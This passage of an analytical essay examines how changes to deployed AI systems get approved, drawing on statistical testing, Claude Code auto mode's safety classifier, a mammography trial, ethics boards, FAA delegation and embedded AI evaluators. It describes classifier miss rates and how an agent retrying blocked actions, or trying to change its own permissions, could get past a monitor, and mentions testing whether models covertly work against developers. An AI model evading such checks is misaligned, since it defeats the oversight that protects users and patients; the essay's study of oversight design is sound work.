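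cases. For a five-point margin at 1% error, that is $2 \times 4.605 / 0.0025$, or about 3,700. With that many cases, there is at most a 1% chance that the measured gain exceeds the true gain by more than five points. A measured gain of five points would therefore be good evidence that the new version is better at all. To show a true gain of five points, the hospital would have to measure ten.

Smaller margins quickly become expensive:

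| Margin | Cases needed at 1% error |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 920 |
| 5 points | about 3,700 |
| 2 points | about 23,000 |
| 1 point | about 92,000 |

If a hypothetical hospital's assistant handles 500 messages a week, collecting 3,700 fresh ones takes more than seven weeks, and the hospital will have made over twenty other changes by then. All 200 hospitals together would produce 100,000 messages a week, enough to test an update they all share. This kind of test therefore suits shared updates much better than local changes, although messages pooled from 200 hospitals are weak evidence of how an update behaves under one hospital's unusual settings.

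The formula gives a conservative estimate because it has to hold for any pattern of scores. If the two versions scored the same on nine cases in ten, the usual bell-curve approximation would require only about 220 cases at a five-point margin. But the formula also assumes that cases are independent, and ten messages from one patient provide less information than ten from different patients.

Lonkar's full procedure takes far more work than the single comparison, for two reasons. First, if an AI model does the scoring, its scores may be too high, so the hospital must check them on a separate sample against a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of staff, and subtract the likely overstatement. Second, the hospital must allow for the number of proposals. If each worthless change has a 1% chance of passing by luck, up to six out of 600 could pass every week. Lonkar therefore sets one error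 allowance for the whole series and gives each new proposal a smaller share of it.

In Lonkar's planning example, a proposal clears its threshold by ten points and the error allowance covers three tests. The first proposal needs about 85,000 observations for each test, and the hundredth needs about 232,000. Four-fifths of these observations are used to check the scorer. No hospital could gather that many with a panel of staff, but it could avoid most of them where software can check the answer exactly, such as whether a visit ended up in the right clinic.

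### Losses that add up

Lonkar's rule compares each update with a fixed reference version, which guards against the gradual decline that a moving baseline allows. Suppose the assistant recognises 95% of urgent messages, and each update may lose up to one percentage point against the version it replaces. After twenty updates that all passed, it could recognise only 75%. If the hospital compares all twenty with the same reference version, the total loss can't exceed one point, apart from the error that the test allows.

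Any reference eventually becomes outdated. Lonkar would let an organisation replace it only after a "bridge test" that compares the new reference with the old one. If $\varepsilon$ is the loss allowed against the current reference, and $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K$ are the losses allowed at each of $K$ replacements, then

$$\text{ability now} \geq \text{original ability} - (\varepsilon + \rho_1 + \dots + \rho_K)$$

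With four replacements and a one-point loss allowed at every stage, the assistant could lose five points in all. People can then decide whether to accept that total. The total is valid only while the hospital measures the same ability in the same way on the same mix of cases. A merger that brings in many older patients would change that mix and make the total invalid. The total also leaves out any ability that nobody thought to protect.

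### An AI reviewer that blocks or refers

A fixed test needs many similar cases and somebody who knows what to measure. For most local changes the hospitals have neither, so they would need a reviewer that can judge a single proposal. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, shows how this can work. Most of the agent actions it reviews aren't lasting changes, but some are, such as an agent's attempt to alter its own permissions.

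Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Actions that can't alter anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later. Most other actions go to a classifier, which at the time was a Claude model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

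| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look nearly eliminates mistaken refusals but misses more real dangers, as happens when a human reviewer demands stronger evidence. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%.

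When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval, and it stops if no user is present. Without this limit, an agent that keeps trying could eventually get something past the classifier. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, which includes sending private code or passwords to outside destinations. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

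The classifier receives the user's request and the action the agent is about to take, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the classifier did worse on the test set of real cases. But without them, the classifier sometimes can't distinguish a file or job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

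In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier versions. If the manager at the invented hospitals wrote "make cancellations easier", an AI reviewer could make the same mistake and pass a rule that cancels visits without asking anyone.

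Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested auto mode for two weeks with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the part of the retest that used attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The attacks were harder than ordinary work, so the 12% and 7% miss rates don't predict how much the classifier misses in daily use. The figures also come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

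Anthropic's earlier article says whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. For most of the invented hospitals' changes, the alternative is no review. About 31 bad changes a year get past the sort, and an AI reviewer with the same rates as auto mode would let through about 5 of them. It would also stop two or three good changes a week for a person to look at, so the improvement would take little human time. But if the AI reviewer replaced the people who review the 30 riskiest changes, it would catch 83% of the bad ones, compared with the 90% those people were assumed to catch.

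Auto mode refers cases to a person mainly after repeated blocks or when the agent asks. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) instead proposes referring any case that is too uncertain. Its reviewing software produces a safety score with two measures of doubt: the model's uncertainty about the case, and how little anyone has checked cases of that kind. If either measure is too high, the system holds the action and sends the case for checking, even when the score looks safe.

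In Malomgré and Simoens's hospital example, an assistant drafts a reply to a patient who may be having side effects and wants to know whether to keep taking a medicine. The hospital has verified few replies of this type, so the draft goes to clinical review. The second measure is valuable because a model can be confident and wrong about unfamiliar cases. They built two demonstrations but acknowledge that they can't yet provide evidence for all the uses they describe.

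### What happened when AI guided the reading of mammograms

Breast cancer screening offers much stronger evidence about what happens when AI takes over part of human review. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-guided reading.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on images with higher scores. Radiologists made every final decision. The software failed on 342 examinations, which then got ordinary double reading.

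*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest results, which add interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

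| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-guided reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, with no sign that they missed more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-guided reading if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%, a limit on loss much like Lonkar's. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. This supports the claim that AI-guided reading is not much worse on this measure and may be better, which is more modest than the 12% reduction reported in Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography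 more effective than standard screening*.

The trial needed so many women because missed cancers are rare, with 82 in one group and 93 in the other. Bad changes that a reviewer misses are also rare. The invented hospitals would need almost three and a half years to make as many changes as there were women in the trial, and many bad changes never become as obvious as a cancer does.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial is not evidence for approval without people. The AI replaced most of the second readings. In a statement reported in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Gommers said the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". For the hospitals, the closest equivalent would be to have two people review each risky change, except those an AI reviewer rates as safe, which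 would need only one.

The way the trial presented the AI's advice may also have mattered. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. The researchers hoped this would make them more alert when cancer was likely and less prone to false alarms when it wasn't, deliberately using the effect of rarity on human searchers. The marks on the image stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished a first reading. The radiologists also didn't simply obey the software, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk 1.2%, despite instructions to recall all of them except obvious false alarms.

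The trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that it didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it isn't yet clear how much the extra detections helped the women.

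### When reviewers miss the same faults

An AI reviewer helps most if it catches what people miss. Suppose people miss 30% of bad changes and the AI misses 17%. If their misses are unrelated, only about 5% of bad changes get past both. But if people also miss everything the AI misses, 17% get past both, and human review catches nothing that the AI doesn't. A flaw that all reviewers miss for the same reason is called a shared blind spot.

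The available figures suggest that automated checks and human reviewers miss many of the same problems. Anthropic's human testers rarely caught the dangerous commands that its classifier let through. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's mammography system detected 25% of the interval cancers in a set of British mammograms. Routine screening had missed all of them, so this is a real gain, but the AI missed the other 75% too. Some of these cancers probably weren't visible yet, so the figure doesn't measure the overlap exactly.

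The overlap could be larger when the reviewer and the system under review come from the same developer, as in auto mode. Both models may have learned the same false assumption from similar training, for example that patients read their messages. Hiding the agent's explanations stops them from persuading the reviewer, but doesn't correct an assumption both models have learned. A model from another developer might help, though it may have learned from much of the same text. Fixed software rules, and staff who know the patients, fail in more clearly different ways. An organisation can measure the overlap by testing each reviewer separately on the same known bad changes and counting the ones they all miss.

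### Passing the wrong test

A test can be statistically sound and still measure the wrong thing. Lonkar simulated 3,000 runs of ten proposals, each with an even chance of being harmful. An automated scorer overrated every proposal by 25 points. When the approval rule used those scores without correction, it accepted at least one harmful proposal in 2,997 runs. About three runs would have contained no harmful proposals by chance, so the rule probably accepted a harmful proposal in every run that had one.

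When the rule checked the scorer against a trusted procedure, it accepted no harmful proposals. With samples of 5,000 it also rejected about a third of the good ones, but with 20,000 it accepted them all. In another simulation, the cases used to check the scorer were unrepresentative and suggested an overstatement of only 5 points. The rule then accepted harmful proposals in all 3,000 runs, even with samples of 100,000, because adding more cases of the same kind doesn't make a sample representative.

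An appointment assistant that rewrites its own prompts may learn to sound more helpful without booking more accurately if an AI model rates its replies. Lonkar recommends exact checks or ratings by staff who don't know which version they are rating.

Average scores also hide rare but serious errors and failures concentrated in a small group of patients. A prompt that loses one urgent message in a thousand lowers the score for urgent messages by a tenth of a percentage point, which is smaller than any margin the hospitals could practically test. If patients who need an interpreter send 2% of messages, and a change makes the assistant fail on a quarter of those, the overall score drops by only half a percentage point. The hospitals would need separate limits for both problems, and each additional test requires more cases.

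A pass mark that works at one site may not work at another. When researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold for flagging a case needed resetting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies to 2025, puts the average accuracy of such systems at about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy in a new screening programme could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, so the review advises against relying on the average without local testing. The same caution applies to an AI that reviews changes. With 200 hospitals, local testing could take up much of the time the AI reviewer was supposed to save.

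### Who approves changes to the reviewer

Automated reviewers also get updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography system on past cases. The old version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the new one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. So the new version agreed more often with the radiologists but was no better at flagging cancers they had missed. In a programme that assigns a second reader to cases with a top score, this update would also change which women get one, even though the rule stayed the same.

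An update to an AI reviewer therefore changes the approval rules, as any change to an evaluator does. If the reviewer at the invented hospitals checked all 600 changes a week, an update that lowered its detection rate from 90% to 80% would let through 31 more bad changes a year. If the assistant's developer also supplied the reviewer, one shared update could change both overnight, and the pass mark that the outpatient manager approved in March might represent a different standard by April.

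Malomgré and Simoens propose releasing the reviewer's updates in numbered, digitally signed batches, with test results and a way to reverse them. AI agents could find flaws and prepare the corrections, while people control the norms, the thresholds and the approval of each release. The system under review also must not be able to edit its reviewer. Auto mode's standard rules, for example, require the classifier to block an agent that tries to change its own permission settings.

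A better overall score is not enough reason to approve an update to the reviewer. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier, its overall score improved even though some attacks it used to catch now got through. The hospitals could run the old and new reviewers on the same stored proposals and have a person read every bad change that only the old one stopped. If the reviewer changed once a month and a person spent a full week on each update, this work would average about nine hours a week.

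## Dividing approval among operators, delegates and auditors

Sorting and automated tests reduce the number of changes a person must approve, but they don't determine who should employ that person. The twelve reviewers in the hypothetical hospital example could work for the developer, for the hospitals, or for one hospital that reviews on behalf of the others. Who employs them affects who can stop a change and who is accountable if patients are harmed.

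### Five arrangements

| Who approves | Who can start a change | Who can stop it | Speed | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, for everyone | Developer | Developer | One review | Developer for the flaw, each hospital to its own patients |
| The developer, with a right for each hospital to refuse | Developer | Developer for all, each hospital for itself | One review plus a waiting period | Both, and they may dispute the split |
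| Each hospital, within central limits | Each hospital | That hospital, or the limits | Fast inside the limits, slow to alter them | Hospital for its choice, developer for the limits |
| One hospital, for all the others | Developer or any member hospital | The reviewing hospital, while the others can only opt out | One review, once an agreement exists | Whoever the agreement names, and each hospital to its own patients |
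| Delegates inside the developer, under outside supervision | Developer | The delegate or the supervisor | Nearly as fast as the developer alone | Developer for the change, supervisor for its supervision |

Contracts and courts can change the entries in the last column, but they can't easily free a hospital from answering to its patients, which it does under every arrangement, including those that give it no say. If the developer approves for everyone, the outpatient manager can do little about an update except complain or look for another supplier.

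A right to refuse gives the manager more control, but using it takes time. If all 200 hospitals spent the usual 48 minutes reviewing each common update, they would together spend 160 hours per update on a decision the developer had already made. Many managers would sensibly skip the review and trust the developer. As when the manager went on holiday, the result then depends on whether an update waits for a hospital's approval or goes ahead unless the hospital vetoes it.

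Central limits suit local changes such as reminder times, where the manager knows more than anyone at the developer. They don't suit retraining, because nobody understands a model's weights well enough to set a range within which a hospital could adjust them. An organisation could easily combine central limits for local changes with a right to refuse shared updates.

When one hospital reviews changes for the rest, it has a reason to review them carefully because it has patients of its own, but it also reviews with its own clinics in mind. Delegates who work for the developer know the system best, but their employer wants the changes approved.

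### One review for 200 hospitals, or 200 reviews

Suppose a common update has a flaw that would affect every hospital, and a reviewer misses it with probability 0.3. With one central review, there is a 30% chance that the flaw reaches all 200 hospitals and a 70% chance that it reaches none. If each hospital reviews the update independently, the number affected follows a binomial distribution with

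$$\text{mean} = 200 \times 0.3 = 60, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{200 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 6.5$$

About 95% of the time, between 47 and 73 hospitals accept the flawed update. The expected number is 60 under both arrangements, but the risks differ:

| Hospitals affected | One central review | 200 independent local reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Practically zero |
| More than 50 | 30% | About 93% |
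| More than 80 | 30% | About 0.1% |
| All 200 | 30% | Practically zero |

The chance that 200 independent reviewers all miss the flaw is $0.3^{200}$, which is less than one in $10^{104}$. The chance that they all catch it is about one in $10^{31}$.

Whether local or central review is better depends on how total harm grows with the number of affected hospitals. If each affected hospital adds the same harm, both are equally bad on average. But suppose the unaffected hospitals can take in the patients of up to 80 others. The number of affected hospitals almost never exceeds that limit under local review, but it does three times in ten under central review. If the limit were only 50, local review would usually exceed it and central review would be safer. Central review is also better when a flaw at any one hospital is enough to cause the full damage, for example by letting an attacker copy every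 hospital's patient records.

Local review has another advantage that the table leaves out. If the roughly 140 hospitals that refuse the flawed update tell the developer why, it can warn the other 60. A single refusal is weak evidence of a flaw, though, because at a false refusal rate of 3%, about six hospitals would refuse a good update. Someone therefore has to set a voting rule for how many refusals stop an update everywhere.

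All this assumes that reviewers miss flaws independently, and they probably don't. They may read the same summary from the developer or rely on the same AI reviewer. If $n$ hospitals each miss a flaw with probability $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two hospitals' misses, the variance of the number affected is

$$n\,m(1-m)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, the standard deviation rises from 6.5 to about 30. The number affected then varies about as much as if ten independent reviewers had each decided for twenty hospitals. Adding hospitals barely raises the equivalent number of independent reviewers, $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$, which can never exceed $1/\rho$, or ten. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 200 reviewers are equivalent to about two independent ones.

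The comparison is also unfair to central review, which took 48 minutes while the local reviews took 160 hours in total. If the developer spent 160 hours on one central review, using copies of many hospitals' settings, and cut the chance of a miss to 10%, the expected number of hospitals affected would fall to 20. There would still be a 10% chance that the failure affected every hospital at once.

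### One ethics board for many hospitals

American medical research has moved from local review to relying on a single reviewer, so there is some experience of what is gained and lost. In the US, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve most research on people before it begins, and can require changes or refuse. A trial at forty hospitals could once need approval from forty boards.

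*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes submitting one low-risk study to boards covering 43 clinics of the US veterans' health service. Thirty-one clinics required review by the full board, ten used a faster procedure, one exempted the study and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Because the protocol was the same and the clinics were similar, the disagreement probably came more from differences between the boards than between the patients, though some boards may have seen a local danger.

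Since January 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has required a single board for most of the multi-site studies it funds. The Common Rule, the regulation that covers research funded by most federal agencies, extended the requirement in January 2020. It allows exceptions where the law, including Native American tribal law, requires local review, and where the funding agency decides that a single board would be unsuitable.

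In outline, reliance works like this:

1. The lead institution proposes a board, or the funding agency names one.
2. Each hospital signs a reliance agreement, which sets out in writing what the board will do and what stays with the hospital. More than a thousand institutions have signed a shared agreement called SMART IRB, so they don't have to negotiate afresh for every study.
3. Each hospital tells the board about local conditions, such as state law, the languages its patients speak and the qualifications of its researchers.
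4. The board reviews the study once and then adds hospitals, with local wording in the consent forms where necessary.
5. Each hospital still trains and supervises its researchers, checks matters such as radiation safety, and reports problems to the board.

A hospital that relies on another's review gives up its own but keeps a veto. Under the Common Rule, hospital officials may disapprove research that the board has approved, but they may not approve research that the board has refused. In the invented example, the outpatient manager could decline an update that the reviewing hospital had accepted, but she couldn't install one that the reviewing hospital had rejected.

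The best-known measurement of time and cost predates the requirement. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner, Murray and colleagues, 2010) compared cancer research sites that used a central board with sites that used their own. Initial reviews finished about 34 days sooner at the sites with the central board and took about six hours less of research staff time. But the central board cost about $55,000 a month more to run than it saved. The researchers thought the savings would be larger if institutions used the board as intended, and duplicate local review would obviously reduce them. The study relied on staff surveys, and sites had chosen whether to join, so some of the difference could be because better-organised sites were more likely to join.

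They did not measure whether central reviews were better or worse, because nobody had a standard definition of a good review. This is the most important gap. The figures support the claim that reliance saves time, but they do not include a detection rate, and the 30% chance of a failure everywhere depends entirely on that rate.

The most common worry is the loss of local knowledge. For *Reliance Agreements and Single IRB Review of Multisite Research*, Lidz, Pivovarova and colleagues (2018) interviewed members and staff of review boards, who were concerned that a distant board wouldn't know a hospital's patients or researchers. People can report on a form that a third of patients speak Spanish, but they are less likely to write down that a particular researcher tends to cut corners, even if they might say so in conversation. The invented reviewing hospital would face the same difficulty with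 199 booking desks.

The other worry is that researchers or their sponsors will look for a lenient board. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether one could be found in *Undercover Tests Show the Institutional Review Board System Is Vulnerable to Unethical Manipulation* (2009). Its investigators invented a company and a surgical gel, and sent three commercial boards a plan to pour the gel into patients' abdomens after operations. Two boards rejected the plan, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Three boards are far too few to estimate how common lenient boards are.

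Choosing among reviewers is dangerous even if none of them is lenient. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing a flaw, a proposer who can try three independent reviewers and keep the best answer gets the flawed change approved with probability

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

Government-funded research is less exposed to this risk because the funding agency has a say in which board is chosen. That doesn't help with trials that companies pay for, where the sponsor can usually pick the board. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring researchers to tell a board about earlier reviews by other boards, but dropped the idea in 2006. The invented hospitals could adopt that rule with little effort. They would also want to appoint the reviewing hospital for a fixed period, so that the developer couldn't choose a new one for each update.

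### Delegates inside an aircraft manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and it has relied on delegates for decades because it can't employ enough engineers to check everything. It used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole company, and the company selects the employees who act for the FAA. Those delegates examine designs and test results and decide whether they meet the regulations. The FAA can keep any of these decisions or take them back.

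Boeing had about 1,500 such delegates when it developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. Boeing's work on the plane was divided into certification plans, each covering one area of the design. The FAA initially delegated about a third of the plans. By November 2016 it had delegated nearly nine-tenths, according to a timeline of the project published in 2020 by the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation.

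Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The original version of MCAS could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016, late in development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation.

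The Inspector General found that Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing the revision in detail. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The FAA had people in the right positions, but some of them based their decisions on a version of the software that Boeing had already replaced.

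Official inquiries agreed that supervision had failed but differed on how much they blamed delegation itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In 2020 the House of Representatives' transport committee went further, reporting that a company pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator test, a delay he considered catastrophic, and that Boeing delegates knew about the test but hadn't told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

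By contrast, a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation found in January 2020 that the delegation system was appropriate and effective, and recommended improving it. This view has some merit, since delegates have approved a great many aircraft parts without disaster, and the alternative is an agency that hires thousands of engineers away from the industry. But that record can't show how the system performs when a company is in a hurry, because most approvals don't test that. In one respect the survey is more worrying than the two crashes, because it suggests that a good share of the delegates were working under pressure when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

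Congress kept delegation and tightened it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, made these changes among others:

- The FAA approves the individual delegates that a manufacturer of large aircraft selects.
- Companies face penalties if their managers interfere with delegates' work, and each engineering delegate has an FAA adviser to talk to.
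- Before delegating decisions about a critical design feature, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's command.

In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the same law found that Boeing had reorganised its delegates so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere, but that retaliation was still possible through decisions about pay and layoffs. Even when a law forbids pressure on delegates, they still know who decides their salaries.

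The FAA has since begun expanding a narrower kind of delegation again. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each finished 737 MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it gave part of this work back, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's decisions with those of its own inspectors. In the invented hospitals, a supervisor could similarly decide on changes every other week and compare those decisions with the ones made in the other weeks. The supervisor would have to review new designs as well as installations, because the 737 MAX's fault was in its design, so even correctly built aircraft had it.

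### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the United States, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models approve their own changes to those models and don't need approval from any outside body (the first row of the table of arrangements). The current dispute is about how closely outsiders may watch.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether models and their training processes behave as intended. Amodei doesn't list stopping a release among their roles. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but unlike bank supervisors, they aren't backed by an agency that can issue orders.

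Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

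Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. An evaluator who needs permission to publish can help close that gap, but the public would have trouble telling whether the company had suppressed a bad result.

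Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they do the following:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
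| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of employee-level access. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, but OpenAI keeps some control over what they contain. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may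 say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

That last condition matters because, in the case of the 737 MAX, people inside Boeing knew things that the documents sent to the regulator left out. An evaluator who hears a worrying account from an engineer but finds no record of it can report only that confirmation was refused. According to Reuters, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Many safety researchers also told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell well short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

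Funding for evaluators is a separate problem. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, though Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day the partnership was announced, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

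Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Because there are few developers and few qualified evaluators, an evaluator who publishes harsh findings may reasonably fear losing access, and a company could come to prefer more lenient evaluators without ever demanding a favourable result. This is the same problem as the lenient ethics board, except that no funding agency has to accept the company's choice.

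The AI evaluators have more independence than FAA delegates but less power. A Boeing delegate could refuse to find that a design met the regulations, whereas if METR sees a problem, it can publish a report and Anthropic can go ahead anyway. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models. There is a case for keeping that responsibility with the developer, since a developer that can point to an evaluator's approval may check less carefully itself. Publishing a report before release also puts some pressure on the developer, because few companies would want to release a model that their own chosen evaluator had just called unsafe. A report published months after release puts much less pressure on the developer.

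Evaluators with a veto would still need tests that justify using it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, who says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. This is a reason to be cautious about a clean report, but a weaker argument against a veto, because whoever decides to release the model relies on the same poor evidence.

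### Which outsiders can refuse

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds little power of its own. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it in September 2026. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. These steps are voluntary, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

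Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer of frontier models must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and whether its internal controls ensure compliance. The auditor must have access to all the necessary material. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the report within 30 days (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

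Under these duties, the auditor reports on compliance but doesn't approve releases. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. Each developer writes its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, so it could pass partly by following rules that it chose. The Act covers individual changes in only one provision. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, but it doesn't have to wait for anyone's permission.

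An annual audit would also find problems late. The invented hospitals would make 31,200 local changes between audits. An auditor could find out whether the approval process had worked, and perhaps get it repaired, but by then most of the bad changes would have been in use for months.

The European Commission holds the strongest power now in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a problem, it may require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

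A provider can update a general-purpose model without the Commission's prior approval, though the Commission might require it to withdraw the model months later. In the older vocabulary, the Commission is on the loop. Its power covers models, but the operator of a deployment can also change prompts, tools and permissions, and examining the model would not reveal those changes.

| Outside body | Can it refuse a change beforehand? | What it can do |
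|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | No | Examine, warn and publish, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Examine, advise and publish within agreed terms |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No | Assess safety practices, if the company keeps its pledge |
| Auditors under Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | No | Report each year on compliance |
| European Commission | No | Investigate, require restriction or withdrawal, and fine |

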